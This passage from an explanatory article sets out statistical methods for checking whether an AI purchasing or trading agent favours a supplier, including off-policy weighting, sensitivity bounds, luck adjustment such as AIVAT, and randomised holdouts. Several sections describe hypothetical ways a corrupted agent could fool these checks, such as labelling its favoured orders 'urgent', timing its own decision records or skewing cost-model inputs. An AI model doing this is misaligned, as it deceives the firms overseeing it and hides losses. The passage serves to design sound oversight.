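The effective sample size here is (210 × 5)² / (210 × 25) = 210, so for this purpose a log of 1,000 orders is as precise as 210 orders. With prices that vary by 15%, the self-normalised estimate has a 95% margin of about $200 either way, so Supplier B's apparent saving of $100 could easily be luck.

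If the agent had chosen B with probability 0.02, about 20 of 1,000 orders would have gone to B, each with a weight of 50. The next table shows the expected figures for a log of 1,000 orders. Its last column shows how many orders a firm would need to log to detect, with 80% power, a 1% difference between B's prices and the benchmark.

| Probability of choosing B | Effective sample size | 95% margin per order | Log needed to detect 1% |
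|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | ±$208 | 8,850 orders |
| 0.02 | 20 | ±$657 | 88,500 orders |
| 0 | 0 | none | impossible |

If the agent never chose B, every weight is zero. Plain weighting then gives an estimated cost of $0, and the self-normalised form divides zero by zero. The doubly robust estimator is more dangerous because its correction is also zero, so it returns the direct method's figure, which looks like any other estimate. Even if that figure is based on B's written quotes, the log contains no purchase to check it against.

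If an agent always picks Supplier A, a firm that suspects favoritism can easily notice it by counting the agent's choices, but can't use the agent's log to work out what the favoritism cost. If the agent picks A only somewhat too often, the favoritism is harder to notice, but its cost is much easier to estimate.

### Correcting for reasons the log contains

Weighting can also remove confounding if the log contains the right probabilities. In the purchasing example, suppose half of the 1,000 orders are routine and cost $10,000 from either supplier, and half are rush orders that cost $11,000 from either. The agent sends B 35% of the routine orders but only 5% of the rush orders, because A has the nearby depot. Overall, it still chooses B 20% of the time.

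The 800 orders from A then average $10,594 and the 200 from B average $10,125, so A looks $469 more expensive although the two suppliers charge the same. With the correct probabilities, each of B's 175 routine orders has a weight of 1/0.35 and each of its 25 rush orders has a weight of 1/0.05, or 20. The weights in each group then add up to 500, and the estimated cost of buying everything from B is $10,500 an order, which is what the firm paid on average.

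The correction makes the estimate less precise. Those 25 rush orders have to represent 500, so the effective sample size falls from 200 to about 88. An unusual bill on one rush order moves the estimate as much as seven equally unusual bills on routine orders would.

The direct method can avoid this noise and often produces narrow error bars, but those bars can miss the true value. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, using data where they knew the right answer. One test used about 10,000 records from a Japanese fashion retailer's site, where a policy's true click rate was 0.420%. The direct method gave a 95% interval of 0.438% to 0.474%. The weighted estimators' intervals were about 20 times wider, but they contained the true rate. In simulated data, the direct method's error didn't shrink as the log grew from 500 to 50,000 records. Lee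 and colleagues attribute the error to a poor outcome model combined with limited overlap, and they note that a richer model can reduce it.

The direct method can also show savings that don't exist. Lee and colleagues simulated up to 20 options whose results didn't depend on the customer, so tailoring the choice to each customer could not beat always using the best option. The direct method still estimated that tailoring would gain as much as 32%, while the doubly robust estimates did not show this false gain. A firm that used the direct method to find the ideal supplier for each past order could wrongly conclude that a sound agent had wasted a lot of money.

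### How quickly precedent runs out

Analysts describe each decision in more detail to remove confounding, but this leaves fewer past decisions that match the description. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) measured this trade-off in a multinational company's purchasing log. The log covered 251,734 purchases from order to payment, with about 1.6 million recorded events and 42 kinds of step, such as recording a delivery or removing a block on a payment.

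They first described each situation by the latest step alone. Then they added the type of item and whether the invoice had to match a goods receipt, and finally the value of the purchase and whether a person or a system was acting. For each description, they measured how much of the log consisted of decisions with few precedents, meaning the same next step had rarely followed the same situation.

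| Description of each case | Situations | Decisions with under 1,000 precedents | Decisions with under 200 precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest step | 42 | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Plus item type and receipt rule | 190 | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Plus value and who acted | 668 | 12.5% | 4.6% |

The firm needs examples of each *choice* in a situation, and these become scarce sooner than examples of the situation itself. Counting situations alone would have hidden much of this problem, because even at the finest level only 4.6% of the events fell in situations with under 1,000 examples.

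The figures probably understate the difficulty for the manufacturer. They show how often the company's own staff and systems took rare steps, but a different policy might take those steps more often, and the figures omit any choice that nobody made. The steps are also broad categories, whereas a purchasing agent might choose among dozens of suppliers. If the agent picked evenly among ten, a policy that always used one of them would match only a tenth of the log. Lee and colleagues also stress this limit.

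Pal and Bhattacharya then built a simple simulated agent from the first 80% of the purchases. It took the most common next step, but referred a case to a person when there were few precedents, the next step was too uncertain or the value was high. At a middle setting, 63.7% of the steps it didn't refer matched what the company had done in the remaining purchases. About 42% of purchases needed no referral, but only 16% went through with no referral and no mismatch. The study measures agreement with past practice, which may itself have been poor, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake. The log can't show what would have happened if the company had taken the agent's step.

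### Reasons missing from the log

If the log contains the true probability the agent used, the firm doesn't need to know the agent's reasons. In the rush-order example, knowing that the agent had a 5% chance of choosing B on a particular order would be enough, even if nobody had recorded that the order was urgent. But many logs contain no probabilities, so analysts have to estimate them from the recorded context. If that context leaves out urgency, they will estimate 20% for every order and get the misleading $10,125.

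Sensitivity analysis asks how wrong the answer could be if something like this happened. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding*, use a model in which hidden factors can change the odds of a choice by at most a factor of Γ (gamma). If *p* is the estimated probability and *p*\* the true one, the model assumes

1/Γ ≤ [*p*/(1 − *p*)] / [*p*\*/(1 − *p*\*)] ≤ Γ.

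When Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. For larger values, the firm calculates the worst case consistent with the data. To find the highest possible cost of always using B, it assumes that B's expensive orders represent more of the missing cases than they seem to, and its cheap orders fewer. Orders above a cutoff price get the weight *p* + (1 − *p*)Γ, and the rest get *p* + (1 − *p*)/Γ. The cutoff is set so that a share Γ/(1 + Γ) of B's orders fall below it, which makes the average weight 1. Swapping the roles of cheap and expensive orders gives the lowest possible cost.

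With Γ at 1.1 and *p* at 0.2, the cheapest 52% of B's orders count 0.93 each and the other 48% count 1.08. If prices follow a bell curve with the usual 15% scatter, the single estimate of $9,900 becomes a range:

| Γ | True chance of choosing B on any order | Possible cost of always choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $9,900 |
| 1.1 | 18.5% to 21.6% | $9,809 to $9,991 |
| 1.5 | 14.3% to 27.3% | $9,514 to $10,286 |
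| 2 | 11.1% to 33.3% | $9,246 to $10,554 |

These ranges leave out ordinary sampling error, and they don't narrow as the log grows. A hidden factor that changes the odds by only 11% could create or hide a $100 difference, which is as large as the bias the manufacturer is looking for. An observational log can therefore support a claim that an agent wastes 10% far more easily than a claim that it wastes 1%.

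Analysts can't learn the right value of Γ from the data, so they have to choose one and defend it. Hess and colleagues tested their method by choosing policies for simulated cases. When hidden factors could change the odds eightfold, policies chosen with their bounds beat random choice by 0.66, compared with 0.07 for the ordinary doubly robust estimator. When the odds could only double, the ordinary estimator did better, beating random choice by 1.30, compared with 1.12 for theirs. They also took data from a randomized stroke trial, dropped patients selectively by blood pressure and treatment, and deleted the blood pressure column. Their method did best there with Γ at 24, a value so cautious that it would make a purchasing estimate useless.

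A small amount of randomized data can help more than a caution factor. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) considers logs in which users choose their own AI model, and the same unrecorded preferences affect both the choice and the rating. The paper supplements the log with a small experiment that assigns models at random and a simulator that reruns each model on saved inputs. The simulator shows what another model would have produced, and the experiment shows how people rate such outputs when they haven't picked the model themselves. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that these two sources are enough to work out each model's value without the log, although the log can make the estimate more precise.

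They tested six ways of combining the sources. One test used an AI judge's scores for 20 models' summaries of 48 news articles, and resampled those scores to simulate the logs and experiments. The table gives the average loss from recommending a model other than the best one.

| Logged ratings | Randomized ratings | Experiment only | Experiment and log pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
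| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when there were only 20 randomized ratings but added little once there were 200. The log alone did about as well as the pooled method here, so confounding did not ruin its estimates. The doubly robust correction made the estimates worse when the experiment was small. For models fitted only on the experiment, it nearly doubled the error in the estimated values, from 0.084 to 0.161, because it relied on so few ratings.

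The proof assumes single, self-contained tasks, so it would not cover an agent that negotiates with a supplier over several days. For simpler purchases, the manufacturer could run a rival agent on saved requests and quotes to see which supplier it would pick. The manufacturer would still need unbiased evidence of how each supplier's deliveries turn out.

### Late results and suppliers that adapt

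Defects can appear months after the price is known, so a firm that evaluates policies on price alone may favor the wrong one. Lee and colleagues, who work at the online marketplace Thumbtack, describe a case where a quick measure was misleading. A marketplace was choosing among about five push notifications. It wanted purchases or similar actions within 30 days, but trained its system on a signal that arrived the same day. Users who gave the signal were more likely to convert later, yet the messages that produced the most signals tended to produce the fewest conversions. The rank correlation was about −0.8, though five messages are too few to be conclusive.

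They reproduced the problem in a simulation. The quick signal and the final result had a correlation of 0.77 for individual users, but ranking the options by the signal gave the exact reverse of their ranking by final result. A policy that maximised the signal did 50% worse than random choice. The purchasing equivalent would be a supplier that wins orders on price and then ships more faulty parts. To detect this, the firm would have to compare each supplier's average price with its average final cost, including returns and delays, because checking whether cheap orders usually turn out well wouldn't reveal it.

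Lee and colleagues later ran a live test using the reward their checks had recommended, but business results did not improve overall. They attribute this to the messages being too similar in the segment that produced most conversions. Choosing a better measure can't help much when the options are nearly equal, as would be the case when choosing among three near-identical suppliers.

Suppliers may also change their behavior when the policy changes. If the manufacturer always bought from B, B might stop offering discounts, and reweighting old orders would not reveal this. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using loan applicants who alter their finances to suit a bank's rule. Two applicants with identical records can have started from different positions, so a new rule would affect them differently. In the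 proposed design, the bank records each applicant's original details, gives rejected applicants a few suggested changes, and tracks which ones they adopt. It can then estimate how hard applicants find it to adapt.

In tests on simulated applicants and on data built from German credit records, this method's estimates approached the true value as the number of applicants grew, but not when the method used wrong assumptions about how applicants respond. A purchasing department could apply the idea by keeping both the quotes suppliers gave before they learned how the agent scores them and their revised quotes.

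### Agents that act in many steps

An AI agent may search a catalogue, open several pages and ask a question before it buys. The weight for this sequence is the product of the probability ratios for every step. If another agent is twice as likely to take each of ten steps, the weight is 1,024. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, measured the ratios for language-model agents in four test environments, including a simulated web shop. The weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, so one recorded sequence could outweigh all the others combined.

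Liu and colleagues instead trained a world model, a program that learns from logs how an environment responds to actions. The agent being evaluated then acts inside this simulation. To test the simulation, they made weaker versions of several agents by replacing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of their actions with random ones. They checked whether the simulation ranked the versions in the same order as the real environment, using rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match.

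| Method | Mean rank correlation over six comparisons |
|---|---|
| World model | 0.82 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.48 |
| Direct method | −0.07 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | −0.61 |

Part of the self-normalised figure is spurious, because some weights were so small that the computer treated them as zero. The world model's result is encouraging, but five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions of one agent. For one household-task agent, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1. The study also tested the order of the versions, not the accuracy of their estimated values. The versions differed widely in quality, and distinguishing an agent that acts at random a quarter of the time from one that never does is much easier than detecting a 1% bias.

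*OTROPE* (2026) matches scored outputs from the logged model with unscored outputs from the new one, so it can be used when the models' probabilities are unavailable. The log must still contain outputs comparable to the new model's.

### When the agent wrote the log

The estimators depend on an accurate log. In many firms, though, the agent being judged writes much of that log, and a corrupted or careless agent can make it unreliable.

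The probabilities are the weakest part of these estimates. A firm could ask its agent to write down how likely it was to choose each supplier, but language models are poor at making choices that match stated probabilities. Joshua Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, to pick between two letters with prescribed probabilities from 1% to 99%. Without a randomization tool, none did so reliably, even when shown their own past choices. When the models could use a random number generator, their choices came much closer to the prescribed probabilities.

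*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports an extreme case in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. When asked to toss a coin described as landing heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%, even though it could correctly identify most of the kinds of distribution described to it. Larger models without special training were no better at sampling. Special training reduced the probability of heads to 4.1%, which is still about eight times the correct value.

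The firm can catch some false probabilities by checking the average weight. If the agent reports a 20% chance of choosing B but chooses it 40% of the time, the weights will average 2 instead of 1. The firm should check this before using the self-normalised estimator, which divides by the average weight and so hides the error. But suppose the agent reports 20% for every order while giving B 35% of the routine orders and 5% of the rush ones. The weights still average 1, and the firm gets the confounded $10,125 again. It would wrongly conclude that a sound agent was wasting $375 an order. To catch this, the firm has to compare reported and actual frequencies separately for rush orders, which requires an independent record of which orders were urgent.

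Choices that look random may also be determined by details nobody recorded. In one of Foster's games, the payoffs gave a player no reason to prefer either option, and the model Gemma 4 picked whichever came first in all 1,440 trials. Its choices split evenly only because Foster had alternated the order of the options. A purchasing agent with the same habit might seem to choose B half the time, even though the order of the quotes determined every choice. If ordinary software shuffled the quotes and the log includes their order, the firm can still use the variation. If the agent arranged the quotes itself, the apparent overlap may not be real.

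Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, suggest also recording, for each decision, an option that the system could have chosen but didn't, and how likely that option was relative to the chosen one. If the system chose A, and the log shows that B was the alternative and A was four times as likely, then the choice between them was a small experiment with known odds of 4 to 1. The firm can average the results of many such experiments without modelling everything that led to each pair. That average covers only pairs that the system actually considered, so it can't show how much the firm lost because the system always left a cheap supplier off its list.

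Athey and colleagues note that some AI providers, including OpenAI and Google, offer the log-probabilities of a response's words for some of their models. These come from the model's own calculation, so they are better evidence than percentages the agent writes in its answer. However, they give the probability of one exact wording, and an agent can say it chose Supplier B in thousands of ways, often after reasoning that has already determined the choice.

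The alternative is to save the complete input, run the same version of the model on it many times, and count how often it picks each supplier. Rare choices take many runs to measure. If the agent has a 2% chance of choosing B, there is a 13% chance that 100 reruns will never produce it. The provider must also keep the old version available.

The agent's control over the recorded context is harder to correct for afterwards. Suppose it marks an order "urgent" whenever it has decided to use Supplier A. The log will then contain no urgent orders from Supplier B, so overlap disappears and the favoritism looks like a sensible response to deadlines. More records of this kind wouldn't help. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about scores from an AI judge that favors long answers.

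A usable log therefore has to come mostly from software that the agent doesn't control. Before the agent chooses, the software should save the purchase request, its deadline, every eligible quote and the exact input the agent received. It should then record the choice, the agent's probability of choosing each option (or enough information to reconstruct it), and the model's version and settings. Later it should add the final invoice, delivery date and any returns to the same record. If the software has saved a factory request with a deadline of a week from Friday, the agent can't later relabel the request as urgent.

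## Subtracting known luck from results

Some of the luck in a purchase can be measured from public data. If the price of wood pulp jumps in the week the agent orders cardboard, the firm can subtract the jump's usual effect on cardboard prices from the price the agent paid. The pulp price is then a control variate, a measured quantity with a known average that an analyst uses to remove part of the noise from a result.

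Let *y* be the price the agent paid relative to the benchmark, *w* a pulp price index, and ω the known average of that index. The adjusted price is

*y*′ = *y* − *c* · (*w* − ω).

The part in brackets averages zero, so subtracting it doesn't change the average of *y*, whatever fixed number the firm uses for *c*. As Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, set out, the best choice is *c* = Cov(*y*, *w*)/Var(*w*). The remaining variance is then

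Var(*y*′) = (1 − ρ²) · Var(*y*),

where ρ is the correlation between the price and the index.

Suppose much of the 15% scatter in the agent's prices comes from raw-material costs that the firm's benchmark is slow to reflect. The index has a standard deviation of 20% around its expected level and a correlation of 0.8 with the agent's prices, so the best *c* is 0.8 × 15/20 = 0.6. If the agent pays 8% above the benchmark in a week when the index is 10% above its expected level, the adjusted price is 8 − 0.6 × 10, or 2% above the benchmark. The 1% premium from favoring Supplier A stays in the adjusted prices, because one manufacturer's cardboard orders don't move the pulp market.

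| Correlation with the index | Scatter left | Orders needed to detect a 1% bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 1,770 |
| 0.5 | 13.0% | 1,320 |
| 0.8 | 9.0% | 640 |
| 0.9 | 6.5% | 340 |
| 0.95 | 4.7% | 170 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the adjustment removes only a quarter of the variance. The choice of *c* also matters. If the firm subtracted the whole change in the index (*c* = 1), the scatter would be 12% instead of 9%, and any *c* above 1.2 would leave more scatter than no adjustment. But an index can remove shocks that hit every order at once, which averaging over more orders can't do.

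The index is no longer pure luck if the agent chooses when to buy. An agent that tends to order when pulp is expensive is making a mistake that the adjustment would hide. The firm can avoid this by using the index from the day the factory requested the goods, so the cost of any delay stays in the agent's score.

### Scoring a poker player

Poker researchers have taken this idea furthest, because luck makes their results very hard to interpret. In 2015 a poker program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory opening bet), which professionals consider a huge margin. But *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

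The AIVAT method needs an estimate of each game position's value to the player, the odds of each chance event, and the probabilities with which the player chooses its moves. After each chance event or move by the player, the evaluator subtracts the average value of everything that could have happened at that point from the estimated value of the new position. The difference is luck, and the evaluator subtracts it from the final result. The evaluator can't correct for the opponent's moves without knowing the opponent's strategy.

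In a simplified example, the agent is equally likely to be dealt a strong hand, worth an estimated $4, or a weak one, worth −$2, so the average value before the deal is $1. With a strong hand, the agent bets 80% of the time, which puts it in a position worth $5. Otherwise it checks (declines to bet), which puts it in a position worth $0. If the opponent calls the bet, the agent has an 80% chance of winning $10 and a 20% chance of losing $10, depending on the last card.

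| Event | Average before | Value after | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gets a strong hand | $1 | $4 | $3 |
| Agent bets | $4 | $5 | $1 |
| Opponent calls | no correction | $6 | none |
| Last card wins | $6 | $10 | $4 |

The agent wins $10, and its adjusted score is 10 − 3 − 1 − 4 = $2. If the last card had gone the other way, the agent would have lost $10, but the luck on that card would have been −10 − 6 = −$16, and the adjusted score would again be $2. That $2 is the $1 the game was worth at the start plus the $1 the opponent gave away by calling.

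If a fault makes the agent bet only 20% of its strong hands, the average before its move falls from $4 to $1. The luck in betting then rises from $1 to $4, so the score for the same hand drops to −$1. The fault lowers the score even though the agent happened to make the right move this time. A firm would want the same effect when a corrupted agent makes a purchase that looks fine.

Burch and colleagues prove that AIVAT is unbiased. Each correction averages zero if the odds are right, so poor value estimates make the score noisier but not wrong on average, as long as the estimates are fixed beforehand. The full method also averages over the private cards the agent could have held, since an opponent who can't see them would have acted the same way.

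They tested it on a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em between two copies of the same program:

| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in chips | Hands needed, compared with counting chips |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 26.0 | 100% |
| Correcting for the cards dealt | 21.3 | 67% |
| Also averaging over possible private cards | 16.1 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.1 | 10% |

Correcting for the cards alone removed only a third of the variance. Most of the reduction came from methods that use the agent's own strategy, which gives firms another reason to record their agents' choice probabilities.

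The size of the gain also depends on how well the value estimates fit the players' strategies. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker made for research, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.8% when the estimates came from the same strategies the players were using, and by 75% when the opponent instead called or raised at random.

### Luck-adjusted scores for language models

In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) used AIVAT to test whether rules written by expert players improve language models' poker. The rules cut GPT-5.5's losses from 132 to 57 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with standard errors of 25 and 21. If AIVAT cut the standard deviation to about a third, as it did for Burch and colleagues, the standard errors without it would have been about 75 and 63, too large to distinguish the improvement from chance.

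Even so, small differences remain hard to detect. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) scored models over 5,000 hands each against a very strong poker program. The best two, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 at their highest reasoning settings, lost 16 and 17.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with standard errors of 3 and 3.7. Detecting a true gap of 1.8 with 80% power would take about 275,000 hands from each model.

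Luck adjustment also can't reveal a fault that the current opponent doesn't exploit. Provost and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors. Someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses to anyone who notices the habit. Similarly, an agent that favors Supplier A among identical quotes would get a perfect score until Supplier A noticed and raised its prices.

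Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, found that AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54 across 71,439 poker hands played by 15 AI agent set-ups. They combined it with two tests that an evaluator can check after every hand. On an approximate test, unadjusted results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as adjusted ones to reach a margin of one big blind, but on a stricter test they needed only 1.37 times as many.

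The stricter test gains so little because its margin depends on the most a player can win or lose in one hand, which was 200 big blinds. With that limit, it needs at least 2,950 hands to reach the same margin, however little noise remains. The approximate test needs far fewer hands, but in a simulation with no real effect it raised false alarms in about 10% of runs instead of the intended 5%. A firm faces the same trade-off if a single order can go disastrously wrong.

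### How bad value estimates spoil the score

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes that nobody adjusts the value estimates to suit the results. Kim and Sandholm violated this assumption using 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus played against human professionals. When they tuned the estimates to make the adjusted scores vary as little as possible, every player appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, about twenty times what poker players consider an immense win rate. The players can't all have won, because one player's winnings are another's losses.

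They then tuned the estimates separately for each of the 14 players, once to make the player look like a winner and once to make the player look like a loser. Both attempts succeeded for every player, with p-values below 10⁻⁶². The original evaluation of Pluribus did not have this flaw, and the adjustment still made a large difference. Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand in actual chips, with a standard error of 88, but gained 48 after the AIVAT adjustment, with a standard error of 25.

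Estimates based on too little data can make results less precise. When Kim and Sandholm trained one set of estimates on a sample of 1,000 hands at a time, the standard error rose from 88 to 99, even though they only scored hands outside the training data. Giving less weight to hands where the estimates were uncertain lowered it to 75, at the risk of a small bias.

The main advice is to fix the value estimates before seeing the evaluation data. *AV-AIVAT* relaxes this slightly by letting the estimates improve during the evaluation, as long as those used for each hand depend only on earlier hands. In simulations with a poor model of the opponent, updating the estimates this way closed about 78% of the gap in variance between fixed estimates and perfect ones.

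### What a poker table has and a firm lacks

The odds of each deal from a 52-card deck can be calculated exactly, but a firm can only estimate the odds that a strike will close a port next month. Suppose a strike adds 20% to prices and affects 10% of orders, but the firm estimates the chance at 5%. Its corrections will then lower the average adjusted price by 1% instead of averaging zero, which is enough to hide the whole premium from favoring Supplier A. Averaging over more orders would not remove this error.

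Firms also rarely have value estimates that everyone accepted beforehand. A manufacturer can't replay last year to learn what a backup supplier was worth, as a poker program can by playing itself millions of times to value a position. Managers often make these estimates after a bad quarter, when they already know which answer would suit them. The business methods below replace the missing odds and values with market prices or models, so each removes some luck but adds its own errors.

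### Factor regression for investments

An investment firm can subtract the luck of the market by regressing the portfolio's returns on factors, which are the returns of the market and of common investment styles:

*R*ₜ − *C*ₜ = α + β₁*F*₁ₜ + β₂*F*₂ₜ + … + *e*ₜ.

*R* is the portfolio's return in period *t*, and *C* is the return on cash. *F*₁ is the market's return above cash, and the other factors might be the difference in returns between small and large companies' shares or between cheap and expensive shares. Each β (beta) measures how strongly the portfolio moves with a factor. Alpha is the average return that the factors don't explain, and *e* is the remaining noise.

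Suppose cash returns 4%, the market returns 14%, and an agent's portfolio with a market beta of 1.2 returns 15%. The portfolio beat the market by 1 percentage point, but its market exposure alone should have earned 1.2 × (14 − 4) = 12 percentage points above cash. It earned 11, so its alpha for the year was −1 percentage point.

The regression can't remove luck specific to the companies in the portfolio, such as a fraud at one bank. But if extra factors cut the unexplained part from 5% a year to 3%, the time a *t*-test typically needs to detect a 1% annual shortfall drops from 100 years to 36.

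Regression can also remove the effects of tampering along with the luck. If someone tampers with the agent so that it buys riskier shares and its market beta rises from 1.0 to 1.1, the extra risk goes into beta, and alpha may not change. The firm should also check the betas, where changes can be detected much sooner than in alpha. If annual volatility is 15% for the market and 5% for the unexplained part of returns, about 90 days of returns are enough to detect this change with 80% power.

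An agent can also earn false alpha from a risk that the regression leaves out, as Oz would by selling the contracts in Foster and Young's hedge fund example. An analyst who tries many sets of factors after seeing the returns can produce almost any alpha, much as Kim and Sandholm did with poker scores.

### Implementation shortfall for trades

When an agent only carries out trades that someone else chose, the firm can ignore whether the investment made money and look at the cost of trading. Implementation shortfall compares the actual trades with an imaginary portfolio that bought everything at once, at the price when someone made the decision. For a purchase, it is

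Σ *qᵢ*(*pᵢ* − *p*₀) + *u*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) + fees,

where the agent bought *qᵢ* shares at each price *pᵢ*, *p*₀ is the price at the decision, *u* is the number of shares it failed to buy, and *p*₁ is the price at the end.

Suppose a manager decides to buy 10,000 shares at $50. The agent buys 8,000 at an average of $50.20 and then gives up, and the price ends at $51. The shortfall is $3,800, or 0.76% of the intended purchase: $1,600 from paying more than $50, $2,000 from the price rise on the 2,000 unbought shares, and $200 in fees. Including the unbought shares matters because otherwise an agent could appear to have low trading costs by skipping every difficult order.

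Measuring each order's shortfall removes the luck of how the investment turns out after the trade, but not the luck of price movements during it. If a share typically moves 2% in a day and the agent spreads its purchases evenly over the day, those movements give each order's shortfall a standard deviation of about 1.15%. Detecting an extra cost of 0.05% would then take about 4,200 independent orders. If the agent finished each order within an hour, about 640 would be enough. The firm can reduce the noise further by using the market's movement during the trade as a control variate.

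The decision price is unreliable if the agent records its own decision time, because the agent can wait to log the decision until the price has risen, which hides the cost of the delay. Some firms instead compare trades with the average price that all traders paid that day, but that average includes the agent's own trades. If the agent accounts for 30% of the day's trading and overpays by 1%, it raises the average by 0.3% and appears to overpay by only 0.7%.

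### Revenue opportunity in airline pricing

An airline's revenue depends heavily on how many people want to fly. Githiri (2016), in *Airline Revenue Management*, a study of South African Airways, gives the example of the Ebola outbreak, which affected the airline's West African revenue regardless of how well it managed its seats. American Airlines' technology division developed a measure that tries to separate the two. It sets the actual revenue between two imaginary results for the same flight:

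score = (actual − no control) / (maximum − no control).

The "no control" figure is what the airline would have earned by accepting bookings as they came until the plane was full. The maximum is what it could have earned if it had known in advance who would want to buy. In Githiri's example, the airline would have earned 240,000 rand with no control, actually earned 260,000 and could have earned at most 280,000, so the score is 50%.

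The stakes are large: American estimated the benefit of its seat controls at $1.4 billion over three years, according to *Yield Management at American Airlines*. But the score does not fully remove the effect of conditions. Mak (1992), in *Revenue Impacts of Airline Yield Management*, simulated a flight with an average demand of 200 passengers and changed only the size of the plane. The same method of allocating seats earned very different scores:

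| Seats | Score |
|---|---|
| 150 | 52% |
| 170 | 34% |
| 190 | 16% |
| 210 | 6% |

With more seats, the airline turns fewer people away, so choosing which customers to accept gains it less. A manager who saw the score drop from 52% to 16% might suspect that the pricing agent had gotten worse when the airline had only switched to a larger plane. Some luck also remains in each flight's score, because the maximum assumes perfect foresight, which nobody could have had. An agent that sensibly saves seats for late business travelers will score badly on a day when few of them come.

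The agent's own decisions can also distort the estimated maximum. The airline's records show only the bookings it accepted, so analysts have to estimate how many other people wanted to fly. If the agent closes the cheap fares too early, the customers it turns away don't appear in the records, and analysts may underestimate demand. In Githiri's example, if this lowered the estimated maximum from 280,000 to 270,000 rand, the score would rise from 50% to 67% with no improvement in revenue.

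*On the robustness of the network-based revenue opportunity model* (2010) proposes simulating such data errors to see how much they affect the score. Pölt, Suhl and colleagues (2013) point to the more basic problem that the traditional measure isn't valid when demand for one fare depends on which others are available. This is common, since many people who would pay $300 for a ticket will buy a $200 one if they can.

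### Should-cost models in purchasing

A should-cost model estimates a fair price from what a product costs to make. A $10,000 order of cardboard boxes might include $5,500 for paper, $1,500 for labor, $500 for energy, $1,000 for transport, and $1,500 for overheads and the supplier's profit. If paper then rises by 10%, the fair price becomes $10,550. An agent that pays $10,700 has overpaid by $150, or 1.4%, whereas a comparison with the old price would put the overpayment at 7%.

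The model removes luck in material, wage and energy costs if the firm updates those costs from public prices. Supplier-specific luck remains, such as a full warehouse or a broken machine. The model's errors also remain. For example, a profit allowance that is $100 too high hides the entire premium on every order. The firm can reduce this problem by comparing suppliers. If the model is wrong by the same amount for all of them, Supplier A's prices should exceed the model's estimates by no more than Supplier B's do, provided the firm compares similar orders and separates out the rush ones.

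An agent can distort the model by influencing its inputs. It might take its figures for labor hours from Supplier A, or specify heavier cardboard than the boxes need because Supplier A makes it. Heavier cardboard costs more, so the fair price rises with the price paid and the gap between them stays normal. To catch this, an engineer who doesn't depend on the agent has to check what the factory needs.

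## Randomised experiments inside firms

Every method of subtracting luck depends on a model or benchmark that may be wrong. A firm can avoid this by running an experiment. For example, software could randomly assign one new order in ten, called the holdout, to the human buyer who did the job before the agent. Because the assignment is random, the agent and the buyer get the same mix of rush orders and strike weeks on average. If their average costs differ by more than luck can explain, the difference comes from how they choose.

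The firm has to count each order in the group to which it was randomly assigned. If the buyer hands difficult orders back to the agent, they should still count as the buyer's, because moving them would bring back the confounding.

A holdout compares the agent with the old method, so it may not reveal that the agent is corrupt. Suppose an uncorrupted agent would pay 2% less than the human buyer, but this agent favors Supplier A, which costs the firm 1%. The holdout will then show a 1% saving, and the firm may well be satisfied. If the firm instead sends the held-out orders to an earlier version of the agent, it can catch a fault introduced by an update, but not one that was there from the start.

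The two groups can also affect each other. If the agent takes the cheapest stock each morning, the buyer pays more, which makes the agent look better than it is. If Supplier A gives volume discounts, splitting the orders may raise prices for both. And if Supplier A learns that a person now handles a tenth of the orders, it may cut its prices on every order until the test ends.

### What a 10% holdout costs

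Suppose a sound agent and the buyer pay the same prices, but the buyer's time costs $60 more per order. The manufacturer places about 900 orders a year, so a 10% holdout costs it $5,400. If the buyer also paid 2% more for the goods, the holdout would cost another $18,000.

The holdout is cheap, but it is very slow. If a share *h* of the orders goes to the buyer, the sample-size formula for 80% power becomes

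*N* = (2.80 · *s*/*d*)² / [*h* · (1 − *h*)],

where *N* counts the orders in both groups. With the usual 15% scatter, a 10% holdout needs about 19,600 orders to detect the 1% overpayment, which would take the manufacturer almost 22 years. A company that placed 900 orders a week would need about five months.

| Share sent to the buyer | Orders needed | Years at 900 orders a year | Extra cost of the buyer's time | Overpaid by a biased agent meanwhile |
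|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19,600 | 22 | $118,000 | $1.77 million |
| 25% | 9,420 | 10 | $141,000 | $706,000 |
| 50% | 7,060 | 8 | $212,000 | $353,000 |

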